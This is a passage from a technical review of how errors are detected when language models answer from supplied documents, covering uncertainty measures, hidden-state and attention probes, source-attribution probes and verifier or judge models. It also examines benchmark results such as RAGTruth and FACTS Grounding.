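so that higher logits mean lower uncertainty. If the conflict had made the models hesitate, uncertainty should have risen. Instead the models were generally as certain of the wrong answers as they had been of the right ones, or more so, and the effect was strongest in Gemma3-12B. In one illustration, Qwen2.5-7B gave "Joe" a logit of 30.6 when asked for the US president. After reading that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it gave the first piece of "Oliver" a logit of 45.3.

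This experiment shows that a model can settle a conflict between its memory and its document without becoming more uncertain, and that using raw logits instead of probabilities, as Ma and colleagues suggest, doesn't necessarily reveal the conflict. It doesn't show how certain a model is when it contradicts its document, because the wrong answers here are faithful to the document. Zhou and colleagues also averaged the *lowest* token uncertainties in each answer, so their measure could miss uncertainty about a single name in an answer that also contains low-uncertainty words like "is" and "the".

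### Where does the comparison go missing?

When a model answers 1998 from memory, the document's 2001 is right there in the prompt. There are three plausible reasons why the contradiction doesn't show up as uncertainty:

- The model never compares its answer with the document.
- The model's hidden states contain the relevant information, but uncertainty measures don't read it.
- The comparison takes place only when a model goes back over the finished answer.

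The model may never compare 1998 with 2001. That would fit what researchers know about recall and copying, since neither requires such a comparison. But it is hard to confirm, because researchers who find no sign of a comparison might have probed the wrong layer or looked for the wrong pattern.

When a model misreads its document, there is direct evidence that the right information is often present in its hidden state but not used in its answer. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models a list of eight entities, each with an assigned obligation, followed by 64 random tokens and a question asking for one entity's obligation. They trained a probe to read the right obligation from the hidden state just before the answer, and tested it on new trials. The pairs were random in every trial, so the probe could not be picking up recall from training, which Cheang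 and colleagues found such signals mainly reflect.

When a model named the wrong obligation, the probe still identified the right one about 32% of the time, on average over the 14 models with enough errors to measure. Picking at random from the eight obligations on the list would be right 12.5% of the time. To check that the probe was reading the assignment, the researchers kept the list fixed and changed only which entity they asked about. The probe's output tended to change accordingly.

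In a version of the task with six pairs, they also pushed the hidden state towards the obligation that the probe had found. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by an average of 17 percentage points, much more than a push in a random direction did. So the information was present in a form that could affect the answer.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found the same thing in a simpler task. The prompt assigns "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text in between, and asks for the first key's value. When Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong word, a probe on its last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time with 256 tokens of filler (chance was about 2%) and 39% of the time with 512. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, repeating the right assignment every 128 tokens raised correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400, so distance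 was evidently a large part of the problem.

These results have limits. In about two thirds of the failures that Ravulapalli and colleagues examined, the probe did not find the right item, and the model may not have held it at all. When a later instruction replaced an earlier one, the probe did little better than guessing from the list, which is worrying for documents with amendments. Both tasks are artificial and have one-word answers. The largest model in the *Legible Failures* experiment, Qwen2.5-14B, made too few errors to analyze.

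Holding the right item also doesn't mean the model compares it with its answer. In *Legible Failures*, the researchers made that comparison themselves, by checking whether the probe's item matched the model's answer. They scored each answer with the probe's confidence, positive if the two matched and negative if they didn't. This score separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 in AUROC. Without the sign, the probe's confidence gained only 0.003, so nearly all the benefit came from checking for agreement.

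The model may compare its answer with the document after writing it, because it calculates the probability of "1998" before "1998" is part of the text it has processed. The first hidden state that can relate the written answer to the document is the one at the answer's own position, one step after the model calculates that probability. A short reply may end at that position.

Running the same text through the same model again would not help by itself. Later tokens can't affect earlier hidden states, so the second run would reproduce the first. Either the input or the model has to change. For example, we could add a question after the answer about whether the document supports it, or have a different model read the text, which is the idea behind observer models.

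*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows that a follow-up question can bring out a comparison that the model's answer doesn't reflect. The model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and half of the conclusions were invalid because of a single change in meaning. It answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887, and moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%. A strong bias towards "yes" had hidden the result of the comparison.

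If the answer here was always "yes", asking repeatedly would have been useless, but the exact probability of "yes" would have been informative. This supports the idea that uncertainty measures can miss a comparison the model has made. But the task required the model to make that comparison, so this doesn't show that a model makes the same check on its own while writing an answer.

The best-supported explanation for misreadings is that the model often holds the right item, but neither its answer nor the usual uncertainty measures fully use it. Overrides could well be different. Both items in these experiments came from the prompt, whereas in an override one comes from the weights. Early suppression might then remove the document's item before the model answers. Researchers could test this by repeating the *Legible Failures* experiment with well-known facts and documents that contradict them.

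### Which departures are hardest to see?

The blind spot should be largest when the model overrides the document with a firm memory. If the memory is shaky, some of the samples are more likely to follow the document.

Misreadings should vary more across samples. If two dates in a document seem about equally relevant, the samples may split between them. In the *Legible Failures* task, the agreement score beat the entropy of the model's output by only 0.025, which could be due to chance, so entropy was also detecting many of the errors. Entropy should do worse when the model consistently prefers the wrong item, for example because it is the most recent one.

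An unsupported addition often resembles an error from missing knowledge. If a model invents the name of a restaurant's chef, it will probably invent different names on different attempts, so semantic entropy should catch the error. It is less likely to catch a stock remark such as the one about credit cards, which the model may add every time because it is true of most restaurants.

Questions that the document doesn't settle seem to produce intermediate uncertainty. Hajji and colleagues plotted the uncertainty scores of a RAUQ variant for Mistral-7B, and unanswerable questions scored higher than answerable ones but lower than questions about things that don't exist. The model mostly answered the unanswerable questions anyway, with an average answer quality of 0.27 out of 1, compared with 0.86 on the answerable ones. The difference in uncertainty between these two kinds of question was clearer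 across datasets than within SQuAD-v2, where a detector would have to separate them. If the document gives two different answers and the model always picks the same one, the samples will agree and may not show even this much uncertainty.

No experiment here measures all four departures on the same models, so this ranking is a prediction.

### What a probe learns from its labels

What a probe detects depends on its training labels, and a document makes the choice of labels harder. Suppose again that the document gives 2001:

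| Model's answer | Label for truth | Label for low entropy | Label for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 in all ten samples | Good | Good | Bad |
| 2001 in all ten samples | Bad | Good | Good |
| 1994 in all ten samples | Bad | Good | Bad |

Even a perfect truth probe would get the first two answers backwards, passing the override and flagging the faithful answer. More data with the same labels would not fix this.

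Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained probes on labels that compared each answer with a known correct one. The probes usually beat measures based only on the output. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for average log probability. But the researchers tested the probes on questions without documents. With the misleading passages from the other half of the study, the same labeling rule would mark an answer wrong for following the passage.

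A probe trained on faithfulness labels could still learn to recognize true statements instead. In most collections the documents are accurate, so faithful answers are nearly always true and unfaithful ones are usually false, and a probe that recognizes truth would do well on the labels. This would show up only where faithfulness and truth differ, such as when the model follows a false document or gives a true answer that its document contradicts.

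Ravulapalli and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by training their probe to identify the right item in the prompt instead of grading the answer. They could do this because every right answer came from a fixed list of 25 obligations. A contract or a medical record has no such list, so anyone using a similar probe would first have to find the items in the document that could answer the question.

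## Can a model's internal states show which source an answer came from?

Suppose a document says Google was founded in 2001, but a model answers 1998 every time. Uncertainty signals miss the contradiction because the model's confidence is high. If 1998 appears nowhere in the document, though, the year must have come from the model's weights. A detector that could identify this source could flag the answer regardless of the model's confidence.

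Researchers have tried two ways to identify an answer's source from a model's internal states. Some measure activity that should occur when the model uses a document, such as attention to it, and check whether the measurement predicts unfaithful answers. Others train probes on answers whose source they already know.

### Attention to the document

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared a model's attention to its context with its attention to the text it had just written. For each attention head they calculated the lookback ratio

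LR = A_context / (A_context + A_new)

where A_context is the head's average attention weight per context token, and A_new is its average weight per token of the answer so far. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each position in the answer gives 1,024 ratios. They averaged these over a stretch of the answer and trained a linear probe to predict whether the stretch was faithful.

The ratio uses averages per token, so it isn't quite the share of attention that goes to the document. If a head puts 80% of its attention on a 1,000-token document and 20% on the 20 tokens written so far, the ratio is 0.0008/(0.0008 + 0.01), or about 0.07. Once the model has written 200 tokens, the same split gives 0.44. A probe could therefore pick up how far into the answer a statement comes, as well as how much the model relied on the document. *LEMON* (2026), a method for monitoring new models, describes the same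 ratio but counts every token of the prompt as context, including instructions.

To get labels, Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 search questions from passages, and had GPT-4o mark the unfaithful parts. They compared the lookback probe with an ordinary probe on the hidden states of layer 28. In one test the probes judged stretches that GPT-4o had already marked off, and in the other they judged every window of eight tokens. The AUROCs were:

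| Test | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Marked stretches, same task | 0.89–0.91 | 0.83–0.91 |
| Marked stretches, other task | 0.82–0.85 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Eight-token windows, same task | 0.85–0.87 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Eight-token windows, other task | 0.66 | 0.58–0.59 |

The bottom row is closest to real use, where nobody has marked the errors in advance and the task may be new. The lookback ratios did better than hidden states in that row, but their score of 0.66 is weak.

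The signal still helped choose between drafts. Chuang and colleagues had the model write eight candidates for each eight-token stretch of text and keep the one with the best lookback score. With a probe trained only on the news summaries, this cut unfaithful summaries on another news dataset from 510 to 414 out of 1,000. Choosing candidates by hidden states instead gave no improvement.

Even a perfect measure of attention would have trouble with misreadings. A model that mistakes the year a company went public for the year it was founded has still attended to the document, but to the wrong part.

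### Copying heads and feed-forward layers

A model can also attend to the right passage and then lose what it read. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, therefore compared what a head attended to with the hidden state that the model ended up with. For each token of the answer, they took the 10% of context tokens that the head attended to most and averaged their last-layer hidden states to get e. If x is the last-layer hidden state of the answer token, the external context score is

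E = (e · x) / (|e| |x|)

This is the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. The logit lens turns the hidden states just before and just after the layer into probabilities for the next token, and the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

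P = JSD(q_before, q_after)

ReDeEP then takes a weighted difference,

H = α ΣP − β ΣE

and averages it over the answer. The sum of P covers late feed-forward layers whose scores tend to be higher in unfaithful answers, and the sum of E covers a selected set of copying heads. A high H should mean that the model added a lot from memory and kept little from the document.

On the training part of RAGTruth, 1,006 of Llama2-7B's 1,024 heads had a higher average E in faithful responses than in unfaithful ones. The heads whose scores tracked errors best were often copying heads, with a correlation of 0.41 to 0.46. Disturbing copying heads or amplifying the chosen feed-forward layers made the model less likely to produce faithful responses. Doing the same to other heads and layers had much less effect.

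Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are only proxies. E measures similarity, and "1998" and "2001" are similar. If a copying head attends to 2001 and the model writes 1998, the two hidden states may be close because both represent years. P has a different problem, since feed-forward layers do more than recall facts, and Geva and colleagues found that attention heads store facts too. (A later section describes a spurious correlation that researchers found behind ReDeEP's score.)

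The version that did best on the Llama2 models also uses more than internal states. It divides the answer and the context into chunks and uses attention to pair each answer chunk with a context chunk. It then calculates E by comparing the two texts in each pair with a separate embedding model.

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) replaces both scores with readings from a semantic entropy probe, to stop harmless differences in wording from affecting the result. Wang reports accuracy 3% to 10% better than ReDeEP's. The new parametric score is the change in predicted semantic entropy across a feed-forward layer. It seems poorly suited to detecting when a firm memory overrides a document, since the probe could predict low entropy both before and after the layer, leaving the score close to zero.

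### Swapping the document

*LUMINA* tests more directly whether a model used a document. It runs the model twice over the same finished answer, once with the real document and once with a random one, and compares the probabilities for each next token. If the probabilities barely change, the model probably wasn't using the document.

Let P(u) be the probability of token u with the real document and Q(u) its probability with the random one. The distance between them is the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

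E = Σ P(u)P(v)k(u,v) + Σ Q(u)Q(v)k(u,v) − 2 Σ P(u)Q(v)k(u,v)

where the sums run over all pairs of tokens. The function k(u,v) measures how alike two tokens are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and is 1 for a token paired with itself.

Suppose the model considers only 1998 and 2001, k between them is 0.8, and the real document raises the probability of 2001 by D. The formula reduces to 2D²(1 − 0.8). If the document raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the distance is 2 × 0.64 × 0.2, or 0.256. If the model overrides the document and the probability rises only from 0 to 0.02, the distance is 0.00016. The method separates these cases well, but the distance also depends on k, so a document that switches the answer between two unrelated words produces a larger distance than one that switches it between two years, even if the model relied on both documents equally.

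To measure the use of memory, LUMINA follows the most likely next token through the layers. Let p_l be its probability at layer l according to the logit lens, p its final probability, and H_l the entropy of the whole prediction at that layer. The score is

R = Σ l (1 − min(p_l/p, 1)) / Σ (l/H_l)

with both sums running over every layer but the last. R is high if the model settles on the token late. Take a four-layer model with a final probability of 0.8 and an entropy of 2 nats at each layer. If p_l is 0.08, 0.4 and 0.8 in the first three layers, R is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. If it stays at 0.08 until the last layer, R is 5.4/3, or 1.8.

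The idea is that late changes come from stored knowledge, but copying can also happen late. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL takes in the document's answer in its middle and late layers. R also partly measures uncertainty, because halving every H_l halves it. With Llama2-13B on RAGTruth, the entropy part of the formula alone gave an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.855 for the full formula, so some of LUMINA's success may come from measuring uncertainty.

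The hallucination score of each token is 0.5R − 0.5E, and the score of the response is the average over its tokens.

Unlike the earlier detectors, LUMINA came with tests of whether its scores measure what they should. E was higher for answers written with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for question answering. R was higher without documents, and higher when the model turned business records into prose than when it summarized news. All four differences were statistically significant for all four models. These results are reassuring, but statistical significance is easy to reach with more than 65,000 tokens per test, and differences in averages don't show that the scores identify the source of any one answer.

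Averaging over the response also hides small errors. Suppose a 100-token summary gets one year wrong. If the year's two tokens score 0.5 and the other 98 score −0.2, the average is −0.186, close to the −0.2 of a summary with no errors. The researchers sampled 50 unfaithful responses that LUMINA had missed, and GPT-5 classified 64% of them as summaries with a contradiction in otherwise well-supported text.

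LUMINA can also flag the correct response to an unanswerable question. If the retrieved pages are irrelevant and the model replies that it can't answer, the reply may depend little on the pages.

### Features that predict errors

RAGLens doesn't define a measure of document use in advance. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, broke the hidden states of each answer into thousands of sparse autoencoder features and kept the ones that best predicted unfaithfulness. The steps are:

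1. Run the model over the document, question and answer, and convert the hidden state of each answer token into features.
2. For each feature, keep its highest value anywhere in the answer.
3. Rank the features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing the value of a feature reduces uncertainty about the label.
4. Fit a model that adds up a separate curve for each selected feature.

Mutual information is

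I(z; y) = Σ p(z, y) log₂ [ p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

for a feature value z and a label y. If a feature is active in 40 of 100 unfaithful answers and 10 of 100 faithful ones, it carries about 0.09 bits. A feature that separated the two groups perfectly would carry 1 bit.

Taking the highest value avoids LUMINA's problem with averages, since one bad token can raise the score. The features are also fairly easy to interpret. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B responds to unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" in a summary of an article that gives no age. Another responds to prominent words that the document supports, and lowers the score.

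RAGLens learns whatever predicts the labels, so its score doesn't measure which source an answer came from. What it learns also depends heavily on its training data. With Llama2-7B, a version trained on RAGTruth's business descriptions had an AUROC of 0.85 on other business descriptions but 0.54 on summaries. A version trained on AggreFact, a set of summaries, scored 0.53 on RAGTruth. A version trained on all of RAGTruth transferred better, scoring 0.80 on AggreFact.

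### What the RAGTruth scores can show

This table lists the AUROCs that researchers reported on RAGTruth, with two probes from earlier sections for comparison. The last column gives results from *LUMINA*, which reran two of the older methods.

| Detector | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama2-13B, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.704 | 0.803 | 0.834 |
| Semantic entropy probes | 0.714 | 0.809 | – |
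| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.824 | 0.806 |
| LUMINA | 0.765 | 0.857 | – |
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.896 | – |

The Llama2-13B scores, which rise steadily from 0.803 to 0.896, don't support a precise ranking of the methods. In the rerun, SAPLMA beats ReDeEP. P(True), the method of simply asking the model whether its answer is true, scores 0.800 on Llama2-13B in the ReDeEP results, 0.754 in the LUMINA results and 0.850 in the RAGLens results. The lowest and highest of these scores differ by more than SAPLMA's and LUMINA's do in the table, even though the model and benchmark are the same.

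Chance explains some of this. RAGTruth's test set has only 450 responses from Llama2-13B, so an AUROC near 0.82 has a margin of error of about 0.04. The methods also use labels differently. Xiong and colleagues trained RAGLens on them, Sun and colleagues used them to choose attention heads and layers, and LUMINA needs no training.

The reported scores for the uncertainty baselines also look unreliable. In the ReDeEP results, perplexity and two other uncertainty measures have the same AUROCs for Llama2-7B as for Llama2-13B, to four decimal places. That is very unlikely by chance, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The RAGLens comparison has the same figures. One of these measures, average token entropy, scored 0.591 for both models in those results, but 0.696 and 0.768 in the LUMINA experiments. In the LUMINA experiments it also scored 0.761 on Mistral-7B, almost as high as LUMINA's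 0.769.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, also warn against comparing scores for one model's responses with scores for a mixture of models' responses. In RAGTruth's test set, the share of bad responses ranges from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B, so a detector that merely recognized Mistral's style would look fairly good on the mixture. Their best detector scored 0.924 on all the responses together but averaged 0.896 on the six models separately. They describe LUMINA's 0.857 as a result for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, but *LUMINA* reports it for Llama2-13B.

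RAGLens probably beats the others on RAGTruth, since its lead is large on both models. But the table doesn't show that detecting the source works better than detecting uncertainty. Semantic entropy probes come within 0.032 of ReDeEP on both models. This isn't surprising, because most errors in RAGTruth are unsupported additions, and many of these resemble ordinary guesses. To find out whether internal states reveal an answer's source, researchers need test cases where they know the source.

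### Answers with a known source

One way to identify an answer's source is to give the model a prompt that contradicts what it has memorised. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) asked four open models for simple facts, then repeated each question after a false statement such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan". They chose false answers to which the model assigned a very low probability, so an answer of "Japan" almost certainly came from the prompt. If the model gave its original answer, they counted the source as memory. They discarded all other answers.

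They trained linear probes on the models' internal activity as the models read the prompt, before answering. To make sure the probes weren't just learning about particular subjects, they divided the facts into eight groups, such as geography and religion, trained on seven and tested on the eighth. The best probe predicted the source with 87% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. As a check, they also probed the first token of the prompt, which can't contain information about the conflict because the conflict begins only at the false answer ("Japan" in the example). Accuracy there was about 50%.

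This might be a useful warning, since it comes before the model has written anything. But every example contains a conflict, so a probe may learn to predict which source the model will follow in a conflict instead of which source an answer came from. Most real documents agree with what the model learned in training or add new information.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) avoids conflicts by comparing documents that were in the model's training data with documents that weren't. If the model's internal activity differs between the two, the model may be recalling the documents it was trained on. But it can still answer by reading a document it has seen before. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that the method shows only average differences, not the source of any one answer, and it calls for experiments that force the model to use one source.

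Brink and colleagues built such a dataset, called AttriWiki, from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. They chose up to three names per passage, mostly avoiding numbers and dates, and tested whether the model could produce each name without being shown it. For "King Henry III", for example, they asked the model who was king of England during the Battle of Evesham, had it finish a dialogue in which one speaker can't remember, and had it continue a passage that stops just before the name. They counted a name as known if the model got it right in any of the three tests.

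They then made sure each answer could come from only one source. If the model knew the name, they removed every mention of it from the passage, so the answer had to come from memory. If the model didn't know the name, they left it in and removed a different one, so the answer had to come from the passage. GPT-4o-mini added an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "The [description] is called". This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The labels are about as certain as such labels can be, though a model might know a name that all three tests missed.

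The main probe mixes the hidden states of all the layers, with weights a_l that it learns and that sum to 1:

p = σ(w · Σ a_l h_l + b)

Here p is the probability that the answer came from memory. The researchers scored the probes by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each source and averages the two scores. A perfect score is 1. This probe scored 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name, and a slightly more complex one reached 0.96. The simpler probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token the model wrote.

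Some of this could come from the text itself, since classifiers that read only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67. A more serious worry is that all the remembered names in AttriWiki are familiar to the model, while all the copied names are unfamiliar. A probe could therefore do well by detecting familiarity, using signals like those Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names.

Tests on other data mostly rule out the possibility that the probe only detects familiarity. Brink and colleagues used SQuAD questions that the model could answer with or without the passage, and the probe attributed 87% of the answers to the passage. A probe that detected familiarity would have attributed them to memory. When the researchers paired known facts with irrelevant passages, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it wasn't just detecting that a passage was there.

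That last check matters for the main results on transfer. Without further training, the probe was right for 92% to 99.6% of answers on SQuAD, where the source was always the passage, and for 96% to 99.6% on WebQuestions, where there was no passage and the source was always memory. A probe could get a perfect score on these two datasets just by detecting whether there was a passage.

A harder test put the right answer in an unrelated passage. Accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.724, and to 0.541 for the more complex probe, barely better than guessing. The probes evidently rely partly on whether the answer appears in the prompt. But the correct label is less certain here than in AttriWiki, because seeing the answer in an unrelated passage might have helped the model produce it.

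The most relevant test for overrides uses the conflicts that Tighidet and colleagues designed. The AttriWiki probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 on them, even though it had never seen a conflict in training, while probes made by Tighidet and colleagues' method scored 0.64 to 0.76. That supports Brink and colleagues' argument for training without conflicts. However, the AttriWiki probe's scores were still well below 0.96, and they varied by subject. On facts about companies and their products, it scored only 0.37 with Mistral-7B and 0.63 with Qwen2.5-7B. Brink and colleagues attribute this to a lack of such facts in AttriWiki.

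### When the wrong source leads to errors

Brink and colleagues also checked whether answers from the wrong source were more often wrong. They used SQuAD questions that the model knew, paired with irrelevant passages, and questions that it didn't know, paired with the right passages. When the probe indicated that the model had relied on an irrelevant passage instead of its memory, errors were up to about 70% more common. When it indicated that the model had relied on memory instead of the right passage, errors were about 30% more common. These increases are relative, so if 20% of answers were wrong when the model used the right source, the rates would be up to about 34% and about 26%.

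The 30% increase is surprisingly small. The model had failed to answer these questions without the passage, so nearly all answers that really came from memory should have been wrong. An error rate close to 100% would be only 30% above normal if the normal rate were about 77%, which seems too high for questions whose answers are in the passage. More likely, the probe misclassified many answers from the passage as coming from memory, or the model knew more than the test showed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that answering from memory is fairly safe.

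Many answers from the right source were wrong too, so even an accurate source probe would miss some errors.

### Source and faithfulness

Knowing where an answer came from doesn't settle whether the document supports it:

| Document | Answer | Source | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded in 2001 | 1998 | Memory | No |
| Founded in 2001, listed in 2004 | 2004 | Document | No |
| Founded in 1998 | 1998 | Memory | Yes |
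| Founded the year France first won the men's football World Cup | 1998 | Both | Yes |

A perfect source detector would catch the override in the first row but miss the misreading, because the model took 2004 from the document. It would raise a false alarm in the third row, where the model gave the same answer as the document without using it. LUMINA has this problem by design, because swapping the document changes little when the model can already produce the answer without it. In the last row, the answer depends on both the document and something the document doesn't contain, so assigning it to one source makes little sense.

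False alarms could easily outnumber real overrides. Suppose a model can answer 1,000 questions from memory, and the documents agree with it on 950 and contradict it on 50. In the SQuAD test, the probe attributed about 13% of answers to memory when both sources were available. At that rate, it would flag about 120 faithful answers among the 950. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 kept its own answer about 9% of the time when all the passages contradicted it, which would mean four or five overrides among the 50. These rates come from different models and tests, so the exact counts are unreliable, but the gap between them is large.

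Someone auditing a system may want to know whether a model is answering from memory, even if every answer so far has matched the document. If the model answers 1998 from memory and the document happens to give the same year, the model might still answer 1998 after the document changes.

Users can also ask the model where its answer came from, but the reply may not reflect what happened. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers let a model answer, altered selected parts of its stored internal states, and then asked it about the source. One hypothesis is that the model has no record of how it produced the answer and checks whether the answer fits its knowledge. If so, a model that copied a true fact from a document might report that the fact came from memory.

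Source attribution could also help decide what to check. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, traced each part of an answer back to the earlier text that contributed most to it. Unfaithful parts tended to depend more on what the model had just written and less on the document. They then gave each part, together with the text it depended on, to a small language model trained to judge whether the two agree. This could catch the misreading in the table, because the sentence about the 2004 listing doesn't support 2004 as the founding year. An override is harder to catch this way. If the model made little use of the sentence that gives 2001, tracing may leave that sentence out, and the small model wouldn't be given the text that contradicts the answer.

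## Can a second reader catch the contradiction?

If the document gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and a model answers 1998, a second model can read both the document and the finished answer. It can compare the two years directly because both are in its input, whereas the first model chose "1998" before that year was part of its text. The second model doesn't need access to the first model's internals, so this method also works on answers from commercial models whose weights are secret.

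The second reader can be a verifier or an observer model. A verifier compares the answer with the document as text and returns a judgment. An observer model reads the same text, but a probe on its hidden states produces the score.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Many verifiers split the answer into claims, look for evidence on each claim, and judge whether the evidence supports it. RT4CHART, the method that Yu and colleagues built, does this in the most detail. Take a document with four sentences:

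1. Google's founding year was 2001.
2. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, met at Stanford.
3. They first worked from a garage in Menlo Park.
4. The company went public three years after its founding.

A model answers: "Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998. The company went public in 2004 and now belongs to Alphabet."

A language model first splits this answer into claims that make sense separately. It doesn't see the document at this stage, so the document can't influence how it words them. A judge model then checks each claim against overlapping windows of the document. The default window is 25 sentences, but two are enough here. If any window contradicts a claim, the claim counts as contradicted for now. Otherwise one supporting window is enough to support it. Finally, the judge checks each claim again with the whole document:

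| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page and Brin founded Google | Supported | Supported | No evidence | Supported |
| Google's founding year was 1998 | Contradicted | No evidence | No evidence | Contradicted |
| Google went public in 2004 | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Supported |
| Google belongs to Alphabet | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

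The third claim follows from sentences 1 and 4 together, but no window contains both. The fourth claim adds information the document doesn't support. RT4CHART flags the whole answer if any claim fails, so it flags this answer.

In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the final check seems mainly to reject claims that had looked supported within a window. On 408 relabelled RAGTruth responses, recall (the share of bad answers that the method flags) rose from 0.655 to 0.718, while precision (the share of flags that are correct) fell slightly, from 0.851 to 0.845. The same happened on their larger relabelled set. In the example, the final check instead clears a claim that the windows had left unsupported, which would reduce false alarms if it were the usual effect.

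Splitting the answer helps more with locating an error than with detecting that there is one. Yu and colleagues compared their full method with giving the same judge model the whole answer in a single prompt. For detecting whether an answer contained an error, the single prompt had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.727, and the full method had 0.776. For marking the wrong words, the scores were 0.081 and 0.404.

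### Scores, highlights and explanations

Simpler verifiers skip some of these steps. MiniCheck is an entailment model, which estimates how likely it is that a document supports a claim. Its developers trained it on examples that larger models wrote. It would ideally give the 1998 claim a low score but wouldn't identify the sentence that contradicts the claim.

LettuceDetect labels every token of the answer as supported or unsupported, so it could highlight "1998" and "now belongs to Alphabet". It doesn't return evidence from the document either. Its larger version has only 396 million parameters and checks a response in about 80 milliseconds.

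On both relabelled sets, more than 90% of LettuceDetect's flags were correct. But it found only 23% of the bad answers in the smaller set, which other researchers had relabelled, and 55% in the larger one, which Yu and colleagues relabelled. This is partly because its developers trained it on RAGTruth's original labels, which omit many of those errors. The larger set may also favor methods like RT4CHART, because people reviewed only the 58% of responses where the judgments of an auditor based on a language model differed from the original labels. Errors that both the auditor and the original annotators missed therefore mostly stayed unmarked.

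RT4CHART found 92% of the bad answers in the larger set, but it labeled only 41% of the answers containing a contradiction as contradictory. It probably flagged some of the rest as lacking evidence. That flag is good enough for blocking an answer, but less useful to someone who needs to find the sentence that refutes it.

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to return a verdict with an explanation. They had a larger model write reasoning, explanations and verdicts for documents and claims with known labels, then discarded examples where the verdict was wrong or the explanation didn't make the right label more probable. They trained Llama on the rest, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for a correct verdict, the right format, and an explanation that led an untrained copy of Llama to the correct verdict. The model could earn that last reward by stating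 the verdict persuasively, so the reward doesn't ensure that the explanation reflects how the model reached its verdict.

FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4 out of 100 on 12 sets of claims, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 86.1, o3 with 82.1 and MiniCheck with 80.7. The lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the 12 sets and tied on one, and FaithLens had the higher average largely because of two sets of summaries. But checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

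Si and colleagues also tested whether splitting claims into smaller ones helped. Splitting changed the average scores of the ten verifiers by at most half a point, but the inputs were already single claims rather than long answers.

The remaining option is to prompt a general-purpose model to act as the judge. *HalluScan* (2026) has the judge split an answer into claims and scores its faithfulness as

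F = (number of supported claims) / (number of claims)

Two of the four claims in the answer about Google are supported, so F is 0.5. A 20-claim answer with one contradiction would score 0.95, so catching single errors with this formula requires a strict threshold.

### How reliable are the judges?

Developers often use prompted judges to rank models. In the FACTS Grounding benchmark, models write detailed answers based only on long documents they are given. The first version, from Google DeepMind (2024), used 1,719 examples and three judges: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced these judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score (74.2%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%).

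To check the judges, Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 responses. The published rates imply these counts:

| Judge | Caught, of 68 ungrounded responses | Wrongly flagged, of 252 grounded responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the original prompt | 10 | 3 |

If the human raters were right, most of the flags from both new judges were false alarms. On average, the two judges passed about 78% of the grounded responses. If that rate held for every model, a model that never departed from its documents would score only about 78%, and a leaderboard score of 74.2% would be close to the maximum. The four highest scores went to models from the two judges' own families. This may be because models tend to rate their own outputs higher, but both companies also make strong models.

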